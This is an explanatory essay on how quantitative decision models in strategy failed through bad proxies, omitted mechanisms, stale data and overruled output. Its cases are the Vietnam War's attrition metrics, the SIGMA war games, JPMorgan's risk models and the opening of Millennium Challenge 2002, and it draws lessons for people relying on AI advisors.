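# Failures of Quantitative Decision Models in Strategy and Their Lessons for AI Advisors

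## What decision models are and how trust in them goes wrong

A decision model is a simplified, usually numerical, representation of a situation that people use to compare courses of action. Governments use them to plan defences against disease, banks to limit what traders may risk, and hospitals to identify patients who need extra care. An AI advisor is a newer aid to the same kind of choice. It is an AI system that gives assessments, forecasts or recommendations to a person, who makes the decision.

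People have sometimes trusted a decision model too much, or ignored or overruled one that was right. Well-documented cases come from the Vietnam War, the 2002 US war game Millennium Challenge, and banks' risk models before the 2008 financial crisis. Explaining what went wrong in these cases requires a few terms, which are easiest to learn from an ordinary model.

### A model on the phone

The route planner on a phone is a decision model that most drivers have used. In *Google Maps 101*, Lau (2020), a manager of the product, describes how one works. The software keeps a history of speeds on each road. On one Californian freeway, for example, traffic typically moves at 65 miles an hour between six and seven in the morning and at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. The planner combines this history with live data from phones on the road to predict traffic later in the journey, then picks a route,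 taking into account road surface, directness and closures. Lau reported that predicted arrival times were accurate for over 97 percent of trips.

The planner has no entry for a passenger who gets carsick on bends. It could have one, but it would always leave out something else. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describe a model as a formal representation of available knowledge, with assumptions about the values of variables, how they interact and how people observe them. Each assumption leaves something out. *Wrong, but Useful*, a study of infectious disease modelling, argues that so many uncertainties enter between the first idea and the finished equations that nobody could list them all.

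Adding detail to a model does not reliably improve it. In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) point out that each small addition to a complex model interacts with everything already there, so extra detail can make the output less accurate. They ask whether a model is adequate for the decision at hand. A route planner that ignores carsickness, for example, is adequate for most trips. This test is stricter than asking whether the model is the best one available.

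### Doubt about the numbers and doubt about the form

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values of the numbers in a model, assuming the model has the right form. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form itself, including what the model leaves out. Van der Bles and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin that someone has flipped and covered. The obvious model gives heads a probability of 50 percent, but that number is slightly uncertain, because if the coin started heads up, the probability is closer to 51 percent. If the person who supplied the coin is a trickster, however, it may have two heads. In that case the probability is 100 percent, and refining the 51 percent estimate would not have revealed this.

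Analysts can estimate parameter uncertainty by running a model many times with different values and reporting the spread, but that spread does not account for errors in the model's structure. Thompson and Smith give an example from climate modelling. Climate models produced a range that should have had a 90 percent probability of containing the global average temperature in 2100, but experts writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, some of whom had worked on those models, judged the real probability to be only about two thirds. Thompson and Smith use the term "Big Surprise" for an event that matters and that the model cannot produce. Anyone who takes the model's range at face value assumes, usually without noticing, that such an event has zero probability.

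Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain on many different days, it should rain on about 80 percent of them. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. On 15 occasions the forecaster had put the chance of rain between 40 and 49 percent, and it rained on 8 of them, or 53 percent, so those forecasts were a little low. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. It also isn't enough to make forecasts useful, because a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone choose a day for an outdoor event.

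Testing a decision model requires a long run of outcomes, which strategy seldom provides. Thompson and Smith distinguish "weather-like" tasks, where daily outcomes reveal a bad model, from "climate-like" tasks, where people must decide before they can test the model. A general planning a war or a bank preparing for a once-in-a-generation crash mostly faces the second kind. Because the record of hits and misses is too short, they have to rely on expert judgement about the model's limits.

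### Four faults

A model can contribute to a bad decision because it measures the wrong thing, omits a mechanism, or uses bad or old data, or because people misreport or overrule its output. These faults need largely different remedies, so it matters which one occurred.

Measuring the wrong thing usually starts with a proxy, a quantity people measure because they cannot directly measure what they care about. A sports team might use 100-metre sprint times as a proxy for athletic ability. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, observes that what is easy to measure is rarely what is important, and that rewards make the mismatch worse. For example, a teacher might notice that pupils who ask questions learn more, and start giving marks for the number of questions. The pupils then ask more questions, including some that get in the way of learning, so the number of questions is no longer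 a good indicator of how much they learn.

A proxy can mislead even without such an incentive. Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that US health providers used to find patients for extra care. The algorithm used a patient's future healthcare cost as a stand-in for illness, as *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* recounts. Providers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients received lower scores for need. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, according to *A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach*. The model would have passed a conventional check, because cost is measured well. The finding concerns one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes.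 A corrected version by the same researchers did better.

A model may also measure the right quantity but omit a mechanism that drives it. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security built a tool to rank 28 biological agents by the risk of a deliberate release. Experts supplied fixed probabilities for terrorists' choices, as one might for floods. The US National Research Council reviewed the tool and objected that terrorists observe defences and shift to weaker targets, so the model should calculate the probability of an attack rather than take it as an input. With fixed probabilities, a new vaccine against one agent lowers the calculated risk but doesn't change the probability of any other attack. The Council suggested models in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and responds, and the defender then reacts to the attack. It advised the department not to base decisions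 on the tool until it had corrected the deficiencies.

A model can leave out the effects of its own users as well as those of an enemy. A route planner that advises each driver separately does not account for the other drivers who get the same advice. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated Florence, Milan and Rome while raising the share of drivers who follow a navigation service from none to all. At full adoption, the variety of roads in use fell by up to 14 percent. In heavy traffic, the services cut carbon dioxide emissions at low adoption, but the benefit often shrank as more drivers joined. In Rome it sometimes reversed, and with one service emissions rose to 9.1 percent above the level with no followers. These results come from simulations that assume the services do not coordinate their users, but they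 show how advice that is good for one driver can be bad for a city when many drivers follow it.

Bad, old or missing data can spoil a model whose measure and mechanisms are sound. Lau writes that when lockdowns cut traffic by up to half in early 2020, the route planner's years of speed records, which had been a reliable guide, no longer matched conditions on the roads. Google changed its models to favour data from the most recent two to four weeks. The National Research Council found that the bioterrorism tool's simulation of the spread of disease needed facts about pathogens that nobody had collected.

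When an organisation misreports or overrules a model's output, the fault is the organisation's, not the model's. The standard recent example is the "London Whale" affair, in which JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office lost $6.2 billion on credit derivatives (Los Angeles Times, 2013). The official account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). In February 2012 one of the bank's risk gauges projected that the trades could lose $6.3 billion. A key risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's news summary, *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*. The close match may be partly luck, and one good projection does not prove that the gauge was good, but the bank did have a warning in time to act on it.

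The office also switched models to get a lower risk figure. After it breached one important risk measure, it adopted an alternative model that immediately halved the measured risk, according to The Hill's *Senate report rips JPMorgan for skirting rules, disguising losses*. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, said that staff had "re-engineered the risk controls to silence the alarms", Compliance Week reported. A more accurate model would not have protected against staff who replaced models when they disliked the results.

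Misreporting can be subtler than this, and it can affect assessments that contain no arithmetic. Van der Bles and colleagues give the example of the British government's September 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons. The original intelligence assessments contained warnings that some of the evidence was thin. The public dossier omitted or blurred those warnings, so its readers could not tell how much to doubt it. An official inquiry, the Butler Review, found no deliberate distortion but called the omission a serious weakness.

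Overruling a model is sometimes right. A driver who can see that the road ahead is flooded should ignore the phone's directions. The difficulty is rejecting a model's output when, and only when, it is wrong, and there is a way to measure how well people do this.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Suppose an advisor gives a yes-or-no recommendation in each of 100 cases and is right in 80. The user accepts 70 of the 80 right recommendations and 15 of the 20 wrong ones, and he decides correctly whenever he rejects a wrong one.

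| | User accepts | User rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice is right (80 cases) | 70 correct decisions | 10 errors (under-reliance) |
| Advice is wrong (20 cases) | 15 errors (over-reliance) | 5 correct decisions |

He ends with 75 correct decisions. He would have had 80 if he had always followed the advisor, because he corrected five of its mistakes but made ten of his own.

His total of 75 correct decisions does not show which habit he should change. If he stopped accepting wrong advice he would reach 90, and if he stopped rejecting right advice he would reach 85. His acceptance rate is even less informative. He accepted 85 of the 100 recommendations, but a more discerning user could also accept 85, including all 80 right ones and only 5 wrong ones, and make 95 correct decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, criticize research that reports only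 how often people agree with an AI system, or how much they say they trust it, because neither figure shows whether they can tell good advice from bad.

Many recent studies ask for the user's own answer before showing the advice, because a person who already had the right answer does not rely on the machine by accepting it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI systems, uses this method. Its participants missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to gain from the AI's help, and the AI misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started out right. The two percentages have different bases, so we cannot tell from them alone which error lost the teams more answers.

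Counting errors also treats them as equally serious, which they often are not. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) considers community health workers who use a medical chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, but one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. Suppose that accepting wrong advice does *k* times as much harm as rejecting right advice. In the worked case, the user's errors then do 15*k* + 10 units of harm, and perfect obedience does 20*k*. If *k* is above 2, the user does less harm with 75 correct decisions than he would by always obeying and getting 80 right. Rejecting correct advice can also be the worse mistake, as it was at JPMorgan, where rejecting a warning meant continuing to trade.

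Calibration lets a user take these harms into account. If over-reliance is *k* times as harmful as under-reliance, he should accept a calibrated advisor's recommendation only when its stated probability of being right exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). When *k* is four, the threshold is 0.8, which Silva Filho and colleagues also derive for false alarms four times as harmful as misses. If the advisor is right only 60% of the time when it states 0.8, the rule will lead him to accept advice he should refuse.

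Automation bias and algorithm aversion each lead people towards one of these errors. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and miss problems it does not flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon a model after seeing it err, even when it performs better than the alternative. The same person may show both, on different days or with different systems.

### What the evidence can show

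The evidence comes in five kinds. Archival cases, built from memoranda, hearings and inquiries, can show step by step how an organisation came to believe or dismiss a number. Statistical re-analysis of old data can show whether a model's output matched events, and whether a simpler method would have matched them better. Experiments can isolate what makes people accept or reject advice, because the researcher controls what each participant sees. Tests of AI systems measure how often an advisor is right and whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Reports from use describe what professionals do when their decisions have real consequences, though often without a comparison group.

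It is unclear how far the results of these experiments apply to a general or a bank's risk officer. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and 7 used a simulated AI system instead of a real one.

Case histories have a different problem, because researchers mostly choose them after something has failed. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how selecting cases by their outcome can distort a conclusion. Scholars had found that governments in a handful of fast-growing economies, including Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, all kept labour under tight control, and inferred that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries on a four-point scale of repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression appeared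 to explain over half of the variation in growth. In the wider sample, which included slow growers, it explained 7 percent, and the slope was slightly negative. Her test left out other influences on growth, so she did not claim to have refuted the theory, but the original cases could not have supported it.

The same reasoning applies to failed models. Even if every recorded disaster involved a confident analyst and a single headline number, we would have little reason to blame either without checking how many successful decisions involved them too. The same bias can make dismissed warnings seem more reliable than they are. The Senate investigated JPMorgan because the bank had lost money. If the risk manager had called the projection garbage and the trades had then made a profit, there would probably have been no hearing, and no record from which to learn how often such dismissals are right.

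## Vietnam: measuring progress in a war of attrition

The United States sent ground troops to South Vietnam in 1965 to fight a communist insurgency, the Viet Cong, and the regular army of North Vietnam. There was seldom a front line, so officials judged progress largely by numbers. Their arguments about those numbers are well documented because Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, commissioned a secret history of the war that leaked in 1971 as the Pentagon Papers. One volume, *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*, reproduces memoranda that analysts wrote in the spring of 1967, before anyone knew how the war would end. These memoranda are useful because the critics of most failures come forward only afterwards.

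### What systems analysis was built for

McNamara had used statistics to help manage the Army Air Forces in the Second World War, as Moïse notes in *The War in Numbers*. According to Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense*, after taking over the Pentagon in 1961 he recruited analysts from places such as RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, hoping to make defence decisions more rational. Charles Hitch, a RAND economist, took charge of the budget. Alain Enthoven, another RAND economist, joined at 30 and later headed the Systems Analysis Office.

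Systems analysis compares policy options by explicit objectives, costs and measured effectiveness. The office's job was to estimate how many forces and weapons a mission needed, how well they had to perform and what they would cost, according to Time's *Too Little McNamara?*, a review of the book Enthoven later wrote with his aide K. Wayne Smith. According to American Heritage, the new methods replaced a mixture of intuition, deals between the armed services and congressional politics.

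The method suits a question such as which missile to buy. Suppose one missile costs $10 million and has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target, and another costs $15 million and has a 90 percent chance. For $300 million the Pentagon can buy 30 of the first, which should destroy 15 targets, or 20 of the second, which should destroy 18, so the more expensive missile is the better buy. The method works here because engineers can test a missile before anyone has to choose, and a target such as a concrete silo does not adapt to the buyer's plans.

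Hitch and Enthoven's planning, programming and budgeting system applied this kind of comparison to the whole defence budget. *How Much Is Enough?*, Enthoven and Smith's (1971) account of the system, is mostly about forces, weapons and budgets, and only one of its nine chapters is about managing a war. Even when applied to forces, weapons and budgets, the method had a weakness that its practitioners recognised. The preface to a survey of systems analysis by RAND (1968) quotes Henry Kissinger's worry that technical studies were becoming too intricate for overworked leaders to absorb.

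### The crossover point

In February 1966 McNamara and the Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, gave General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, goals for the year. These included bringing more of the population into secure areas and inflicting losses on the enemy as fast as it could put men into the field. Daddis (2009), in *No Sure Victory*, a history of how the Army measured progress, finds that Westmoreland saw these goals as a sequence, with attrition first.

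In the attrition model, the enemy's strength next week equals his strength this week, minus losses, plus replacements. Officials called the point at which losses begin to exceed replacements the crossover point. Past that point in the model, the enemy's army shrinks every week until he gives up or has no soldiers left.

On 27 April 1967 Westmoreland told President Lyndon Johnson that the enemy had 285,000 men in South Vietnam, and that US forces had apparently reached the crossover point the month before, except in the two northernmost provinces. He wanted more troops. He thought the war could last five years with the 470,000 already planned, three with 565,000, and two with 665,000. Johnson asked, "When we add divisions can't the enemy add divisions?" According to official figures released in late April, the enemy had lost nearly 25,000 men in the first 12 weeks of the year, but nearly 4,000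 more than that had arrived from the North.

US intelligence agencies estimated that the enemy could replace 3,265 men a week indefinitely. Enthoven's staff took the enemy's highest recent losses, from January to March 1967, and scaled them up for the larger forces that Westmoreland wanted.

| US personnel in South Vietnam | Projected enemy losses per week | Compared with 3,265 replacements |
| --- | --- | --- |
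| About 483,000 (approved) | 3,188 | 77 below |
| About 559,000 (Westmoreland's minimum request) | 3,404 | 139 above |
| About 676,000 (his preferred force) | 3,696 | 431 above |

The analysts calculated that, at a net loss of 431 men a week, it would take more than ten years to eliminate the enemy's forces. Dividing Westmoreland's figure of 285,000 by 431 gives nearly 13 years, and with the force in his minimum request it would have taken nearly 40. These were the favourable cases. At the average loss rate for 1966, the enemy would lose only 2,121 men a week against the approved force and could easily replace them.

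The projections also assumed that enemy losses would rise in proportion to US strength, and Enthoven did not believe it. He pointed out that between the first and last quarters of 1966, US forces had grown by 23 percent but enemy losses by only 13 percent.

### Who started the fights

The crossover calculation fails if the enemy can decide how often to fight. Suppose the enemy can replace 3,000 men a week and loses 30 in each fight. There are 120 fights a week, of which the enemy starts 100 and the Americans start 20. The enemy loses 3,600 men a week, which is past the crossover point. The Americans then double their troops and start 40 fights a week. If the enemy now starts only 50, there are 90 fights in all and it loses 2,700 men, fewer than it can replace, so its army grows again. Its losses would double to 7,200 only if it also started twice as many fights as before.

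The enemy's weekly losses are *c*(*aF* + *E*), where *c* is the enemy's loss per fight, *F* is the size of the US force, *a* is the number of fights each unit of that force can start in a week, and *E* is the number the enemy starts. Sending more troops raises only *F*. If *E* is much larger than *aF*, the enemy largely controls its own losses.

The Systems Analysis Office set out to determine whether *E* was large. On 4 May 1967 McNamara received its classification of 56 fights from 1966, all involving a platoon or more, for which it had detailed and reliable accounts.

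| How the fight developed | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Enemy attacked US troops as they landed | 7 |
| Enemy attacked a US defensive perimeter | 17 |
| Enemy ambushed or surrounded a moving US unit | 13 |
| US unit was surprised by a dug-in enemy | 7 |
| US unit engaged a dug-in enemy whose position it knew | 3 |
| US unit ambushed a moving enemy unit | 5 |
| Both sides met by chance | 4 |

The enemy attacked first in 37 of the 56 fights, or 66 percent. The office preferred a figure of 84 percent, which also counted ten fights against a dug-in enemy, because it reasoned that those soldiers had chosen to stand and fight. That is less certain, since some of them may have had no time to leave. A draft by Enthoven a few days earlier had used an even higher figure, over 90 percent of company-sized fights. The sample also included only fights that someone had described well, which may differ from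 the rest. But an Army study of different battles, from late 1965 and early 1966, found that the enemy had started 88 percent of them, so the conclusion that the enemy started most fights does not depend on how one office classified them.

The analysts estimated that the enemy could hold its losses to about 2,000 a week whatever the size of the US force. Enthoven suspected that Hanoi was keeping losses low enough to sustain for years, yet high enough to tempt Washington into sending more troops until American voters rejected the war. This was a guess about Hanoi's intentions, but the estimate alone was enough to undermine the case for reinforcements.

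The command knew that the enemy could decline to fight. In 1965 General William DePuy had said in a briefing that the more often search operations succeeded, the less often the Viet Cong would stand and fight. The office complained to McNamara that the command had not used this knowledge when calculating how many troops it needed. The error was therefore structural, like the fixed attack probabilities in the bioterrorism tool, and better data on weekly losses could not have corrected it. The decision that followed in the summer was a compromise, which the Pentagon Papers describe under the heading "Slightly More of the Same".

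### The body count

The command estimated enemy losses mainly from the body count, the number of enemy dead that troops reported finding on the battlefield. For every 100 known dead, it added 28 men, and 35 by 1967, to allow for those who would die of their wounds or be permanently disabled.

The officers who supplied the body counts also depended on them for promotion. Moïse records that some counted dead civilians as soldiers and others made numbers up. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led US forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, recalled that when he told his superiors he did not know the body count after a battle, they told him to make one up. He would say 250 to get rid of them.

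The body count also changed what units did. *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017) explains that field commanders typically served for six or twelve months. Winning a district's support for the government took far longer, but an officer could raise his body count within a few weeks by hunting for the enemy. In Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Infantry Division under General Julian Ewell reported 10,899 enemy dead but recovered 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies, which raises doubts about how many of the dead were fighters. Officials responsible for winning over the countryside were furious because the operation had undone years of their work, but Ewell received a promotion and a higher command.

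Other measures caused similar trouble. In 1964, according to Moïse, US advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. The crews moved to crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, and spent less time where they were more likely to find smugglers.

Historians doubt that total enemy losses were wildly exaggerated. Moïse thinks uncounted deaths roughly balanced the invented ones, because some men died of disease, in bombardments, or after their comrades had carried them away. Askonas puts the error in the overall total at no more than 15 or 20 percent. Their reasons are hard to reconcile, since Askonas credits careful assessment of deaths from artillery and bombing, while Moïse says troops could seldom inspect those areas. If Moïse is right, the total was roughly correct because two large errors cancelled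 out. With luck, a planner in Saigon could have used such a total, but a general comparing two battalion commanders could not have relied on their counts.

### How many enemies there were

To tell whether the enemy's army was shrinking, the command also needed to know its size. Its January 1966 report listed 79,600 regular combat troops, which Moïse considers a little low but the command's most reliable figure up to then. The report also listed 16,911 support personnel, 103,573 guerrillas and militia, and 39,175 political workers. The last two figures were based on almost no research, and the reported number of political workers did not change until October 1967.

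By early 1967 the command's own analysts knew that these figures were too low. In May their chief, General Joseph McChristian, was ready to double the estimate for the political category and raise the one for guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland, worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, blocked the change. The CIA had been waiting for McChristian to correct the numbers, and at conferences that summer it pressed for higher ones.

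The command had given the press an official total of 297,000. Even the lowest estimates its analysts could argue for came to well over 400,000. McChristian's successor, General Phillip Davidson, told his officers that headquarters would not accept a total above the published one. One analyst later described the experience in an article called "Being Ordered to Lie".

The command resolved the dispute by changing what it counted. In October it dropped the militia and the political workers from the total and raised most of its other estimates, including those for guerrillas and support troops. The total fell that month from 295,840 to 235,852. It is debatable whether part-time village militia belong in a count of soldiers, but the generals had proposed leaving them out because of how a higher total would look in the newspapers.

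Pressure to keep the numbers low then spread to the count of regular troops, which had been the command's most accurate. Its report for 31 January 1968 listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese army units in the South. By July, the command had raised the January figure to 93,501. The communists' Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam, began in the last days of that January. Moïse thinks an honest count might have made people take warnings of an attack more seriously. A year-end assessment in the Pentagon Papers had described the enemy in late 1967 as resorting to desperate tactics that only failed.

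The dispute also affected the crossover calculation. If the enemy had 400,000 men instead of 285,000, eliminating them at 431 a week would take almost 18 years. Robert Komer, a White House adviser who believed the United States was winning, told Johnson in April 1967 that he flatly questioned the strength estimates, especially the figures for Viet Cong recruiting and losses in the South.

### Grading the hamlets

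Killing enemy soldiers was meant to make villages safe for the South Vietnamese government, and from 1967 the Americans tried to measure that safety directly with the Hamlet Evaluation System. The Pentagon's analysis office created the system on the Secretary of Defense's instructions, according to the National Archives' *User Note* on the system's files. Each month the system collected answers to questions about the security, politics and living conditions of every hamlet on its list.

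In the first version, the American adviser in each district graded each of his hamlets from A to E on a list of security and development items, and the average became the hamlet's overall grade. An A meant that the government had practically eliminated the Viet Cong and was providing services such as schools and health care. B and C meant reasonably secure government control. D meant that the Viet Cong were a significant presence at night, and E meant that they dominated at night and government programmes had little effect even by day. Hamlets under outright Viet Cong control had a separate category.

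A revised version of the Hamlet Evaluation System, in use from about 1970, had advisers answer more factual questions and left the grading to a computer. The manuals collected in Ctrl + All's *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)* include a program called "Bayesian Score". Bayes' rule starts with a probability for each possible grade and adjusts it according to how typical each answer is of hamlets with that grade.

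In a simplified example with invented numbers, a hamlet is graded either secure or contested, and the two grades start out equally likely. The adviser reports that no armed guerrillas entered the hamlet last month. If that is true of 90 percent of secure hamlets and 30 percent of contested ones, the odds that the hamlet is secure become three to one. He then reports that the hamlet chief sleeps at home. If 80 percent of chiefs in secure hamlets do so, and 20 percent in contested ones, the odds rise fourfold to twelve to one, a probability of about 92 percent. The second step assumes that the two answers are independent evidence. If the chief sleeps at home only because no guerrillas have come, the program has counted much of the same evidence twice.

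Feichtinger (2022) notes in *Computing Counterinsurgency* that the system was highly controversial at the time. Moïse identifies two reasons why the grades were too high. First, American and Vietnamese officers could influence the ratings of areas where their careers depended on success. Second, the government might not recognise a community as a hamlet if the Viet Cong had complete control there, in which case it was not counted. During 1967 the Americans found hundreds of hamlets missing from the government's lists.

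RAND's *Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)* found that two underlying factors, security and development, accounted for about 95 percent of the variation the questions had in common. The answers were therefore consistent with one another, but they could still have been wrong, because an adviser who is too hopeful about one question may be too hopeful about them all.

Moïse still considers the hamlet grades more realistic than the body count or the estimates of enemy strength, and his figures partly support this. Hamlets graded A, B or C made up 45 percent of those rated in January 1968 and 40 percent that May, after the Tet Offensive, so the grades could reflect setbacks. The share then rose to 60 percent in January 1969 and 81 percent a year later. Less than 4 percent had an A by then, because the government was spreading thin control over as many hamlets as it could. Economists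 have since used the grades in a natural experiment.

Counting people instead of hamlets gave a more favorable picture. In January 1967, 40 percent of the hamlets had one of the top three grades, but they held 55 percent of the population, partly because people had fled Viet Cong areas to escape American and South Vietnamese bombing and shelling. The population measure could therefore show progress when shelling drove people out of their villages.

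### The SIGMA war games

The Pentagon had tested some of its assumptions about the war before it sent ground troops. Between 1962 and 1967, its Joint Staff ran the SIGMA games, in which officials acted out a crisis in Southeast Asia. The Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* covers a game played from 6 to 9 April 1964 by three teams of about 15 players. The game used free adjudication, meaning the controllers judged the results of each side's actions instead of looking them up in a table.

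A second game followed in the late summer of 1964, a few months before the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that the games kept reaching the same result even when the players, rules and scenarios changed. The American team bombed the North, the North absorbed the damage and went on fighting in the South, and the United States ended up in a long war with growing political trouble at home. The director of the 1964 games thought North Vietnam could probably withstand all the air attacks and raids that South Vietnam could then mount.

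Unlike the crossover calculation, these games included an opponent who could change his plans. After the 1962 game, the red team, which played the enemy, explained that it had aimed to win even if that took years, while the Americans seemed to be trying not to lose.

Several players took the lesson seriously. George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, asked Rusk in 1964 why the government was considering air attacks that a recent war game had shown to be ineffective. John McCone, the director of the CIA, also lost confidence in bombing. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force objected that the games gave too little weight to airpower, and McNamara complained that they put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to Johnson. Ford's CIA study of the period, *The US Decision To Go Big*, concludes that policymakers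 ignored game results that did not support their enthusiasm for bombing.

LeMay's objection was reasonable in principle. When controllers decide what a bombing raid achieves, their opinion of bombing affects the result, and nobody in 1964 had a record of past games to check their judgement against. The Hoover Institution notes that the games predicted the dates when the bombing began and the Marines landed at Da Nang, which is impressive but may be partly luck. Sceptics had grounds to ask for another game with different controllers. But several games had produced the same result, which was a reason to take the warning more seriously, and the United States still went ahead with the bombing.

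### Did the analysts lose the war?

According to Barrett's review of their book in Time, Enthoven and Smith say that their office's technical role under McNamara kept it out of the major decisions on Vietnam, and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff dismissed the informal studies it offered. Some of those studies criticised the body count, and others found that even if the count was accurate, the enemy had enough men left to fight for years. This account differs from the popular story, in which McNamara's young analysts tried to run the war with computers and lost it because they trusted the body count.

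Enthoven and Smith had their own reputations to defend, but the memoranda of 1967 support their account of the studies. The record of the office's influence is more mixed. It had already helped to limit troop numbers by warning that American spending would drive up prices in South Vietnam, and the Pentagon Papers call it the vanguard of the resistance to Westmoreland's 1967 request. The analysts could slow the growth of a strategy they had not chosen, but by then nearly half a million Americans were in Vietnam or on their way.

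The command also used measures other than the body count. Daddis wrote his history partly to correct the belief that the body count was its only guide, and Askonas, who draws on Daddis's work, counts over 180 measures reaching headquarters. The chapter *Reconsidering American Strategy in Vietnam* (2025) also rejects the view that the command was interested only in attrition, since Westmoreland believed he faced both a conventional army and an insurgency. This makes it harder to blame a single bad number. Askonas argues that the staff could not make sense of the data because they had so many indicators and no agreement on which mattered most, and that adding a better indicator would not have helped them decide what to do.

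McNamara's role is harder to judge. The historian Aurélie Basha i Novosejt, in the *Conclusion* of her archival study *I Made Mistakes*, describes him as an early doubter who resisted sending troops because of the cost and was the leading advocate of withdrawal whenever it was a real option. Documents from the time support part of this account. When Johnson asked in December 1965 whether victory was uncertain whatever the military did, McNamara said it was. In his secret memorandum of October 1966, *Actions Recommended for Vietnam*, he told Johnson that he saw no reasonable way to end the war soon and that the enemy meant to wait the Americans out. He recommended holding US force levels steady.

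McNamara was less open to other people's doubts than to his own. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau used the kind of statistics he favoured to show that the war was going badly. Moïse writes that McNamara was furious and asked Rusk to make sure nothing like it happened again. Two months later he admitted that the bureau had been right about the trend. Basha i Novosejt also finds that he hid the war's cost from Congress. Until 1968 his department budgeted on the assumption that the fighting would end by June.

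The error is nonetheless named after McNamara. Writers usually trace the phrase "McNamara fallacy" to Daniel Yankelovich, an American pollster, who described it in the early 1970s as a sequence of four steps. People first measure what is easy to measure. They then ignore the rest or give it an arbitrary number, presume that it is unimportant, and finally behave as if it did not exist. The 39,175 political workers are a good example of an arbitrary number, and McNamara's complaint about human emotions in the SIGMA games is close to the third step. The phrase fits the crossover point less well, because people could measure how often the enemy chose to fight, and McNamara had the figures in May 1967.

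## Millennium Challenge 2002: a war game whose results were overruled

Officials who disliked the results of the SIGMA games ignored them. The organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002, a far larger war game, reversed an unwelcome result and dictated many of the enemy's moves for the rest of the game. They later cited the exercise as evidence for the ideas it was supposed to test.

Much of what outsiders know comes from Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine Corps lieutenant general who played the enemy. He wrote a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), dated 12 August 2002, while the exercise was still running. A fellow at the National Security Archive requested it in 2013, and the Pentagon released part of it eleven years later (National Security Archive, 2024). In the report, Van Riper lists his complaints and estimates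 how badly each problem spoiled the test. He was hardly neutral, since he already distrusted the ideas involved. But he rated several of his own complaints as minor, and the organisers later confirmed the most serious one.

### The design

Congress ordered the exercise, which cost $250 million according to Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015). U.S. Joint Forces Command, a three-year-old headquarters that developed ways for the armed services to fight together, spent two years preparing it. The exercise ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002 and involved 13,500 personnel. Some moved real troops and equipment at nine training sites, while others worked from 17 simulation centres.

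The scenario was set in 2007. Army Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led the Blue team of 350, which represented the United States. Van Riper led the Red team of 90 and played a rogue general in a Middle Eastern country. The organisers linked 42 of the services' simulation programs to track the fighting. A control group under Gary Luck, a retired Army general, watched both sides and adjudicated the game.

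General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had personally picked Van Riper. Before the exercise, Kernan promised free play and said the opposing force "has the ability to win here".

### A database of the enemy

The exercise was meant to test a theory called effects-based operations. Planners start with the enemy behaviour the commander wants and work back to the military, diplomatic or economic actions that should produce it. They need a good forecast of how the enemy will respond, which Operational Net Assessment was supposed to help provide. It was partly a process and partly a database that described the enemy as connected political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information systems.

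U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Doctrinal Implications of Operational Net Assessment (ONA)* (2004) explains the database with an imaginary strait that Red might close to shipping. Planners first state the effect they want, such as Red not mining the strait. Analysts then list the "nodes", the people, places and things that bear on that effect. Ports and airfields are nodes because Red could lay mines from them. Red's leader is also a node, as are the leaders of neutral countries whose trade the mines would hurt. Analysts link each node to possible actions, such as bombing a port or putting economic pressure on the leader, and then add the resources each action needs and its likely side effects. In a crisis, planners look up the effect and find a range of options already analysed.

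Some of these links are much more reliable than others. Red cannot lay mines from a port that no longer works, but a leader under economic pressure might give in or lay his mines sooner. The command described the enemy as adaptive, yet a link in a database records what an analyst expected him to do before he had a chance to adapt. The fixed attack probabilities in the bioterrorism tool had a similar weakness.

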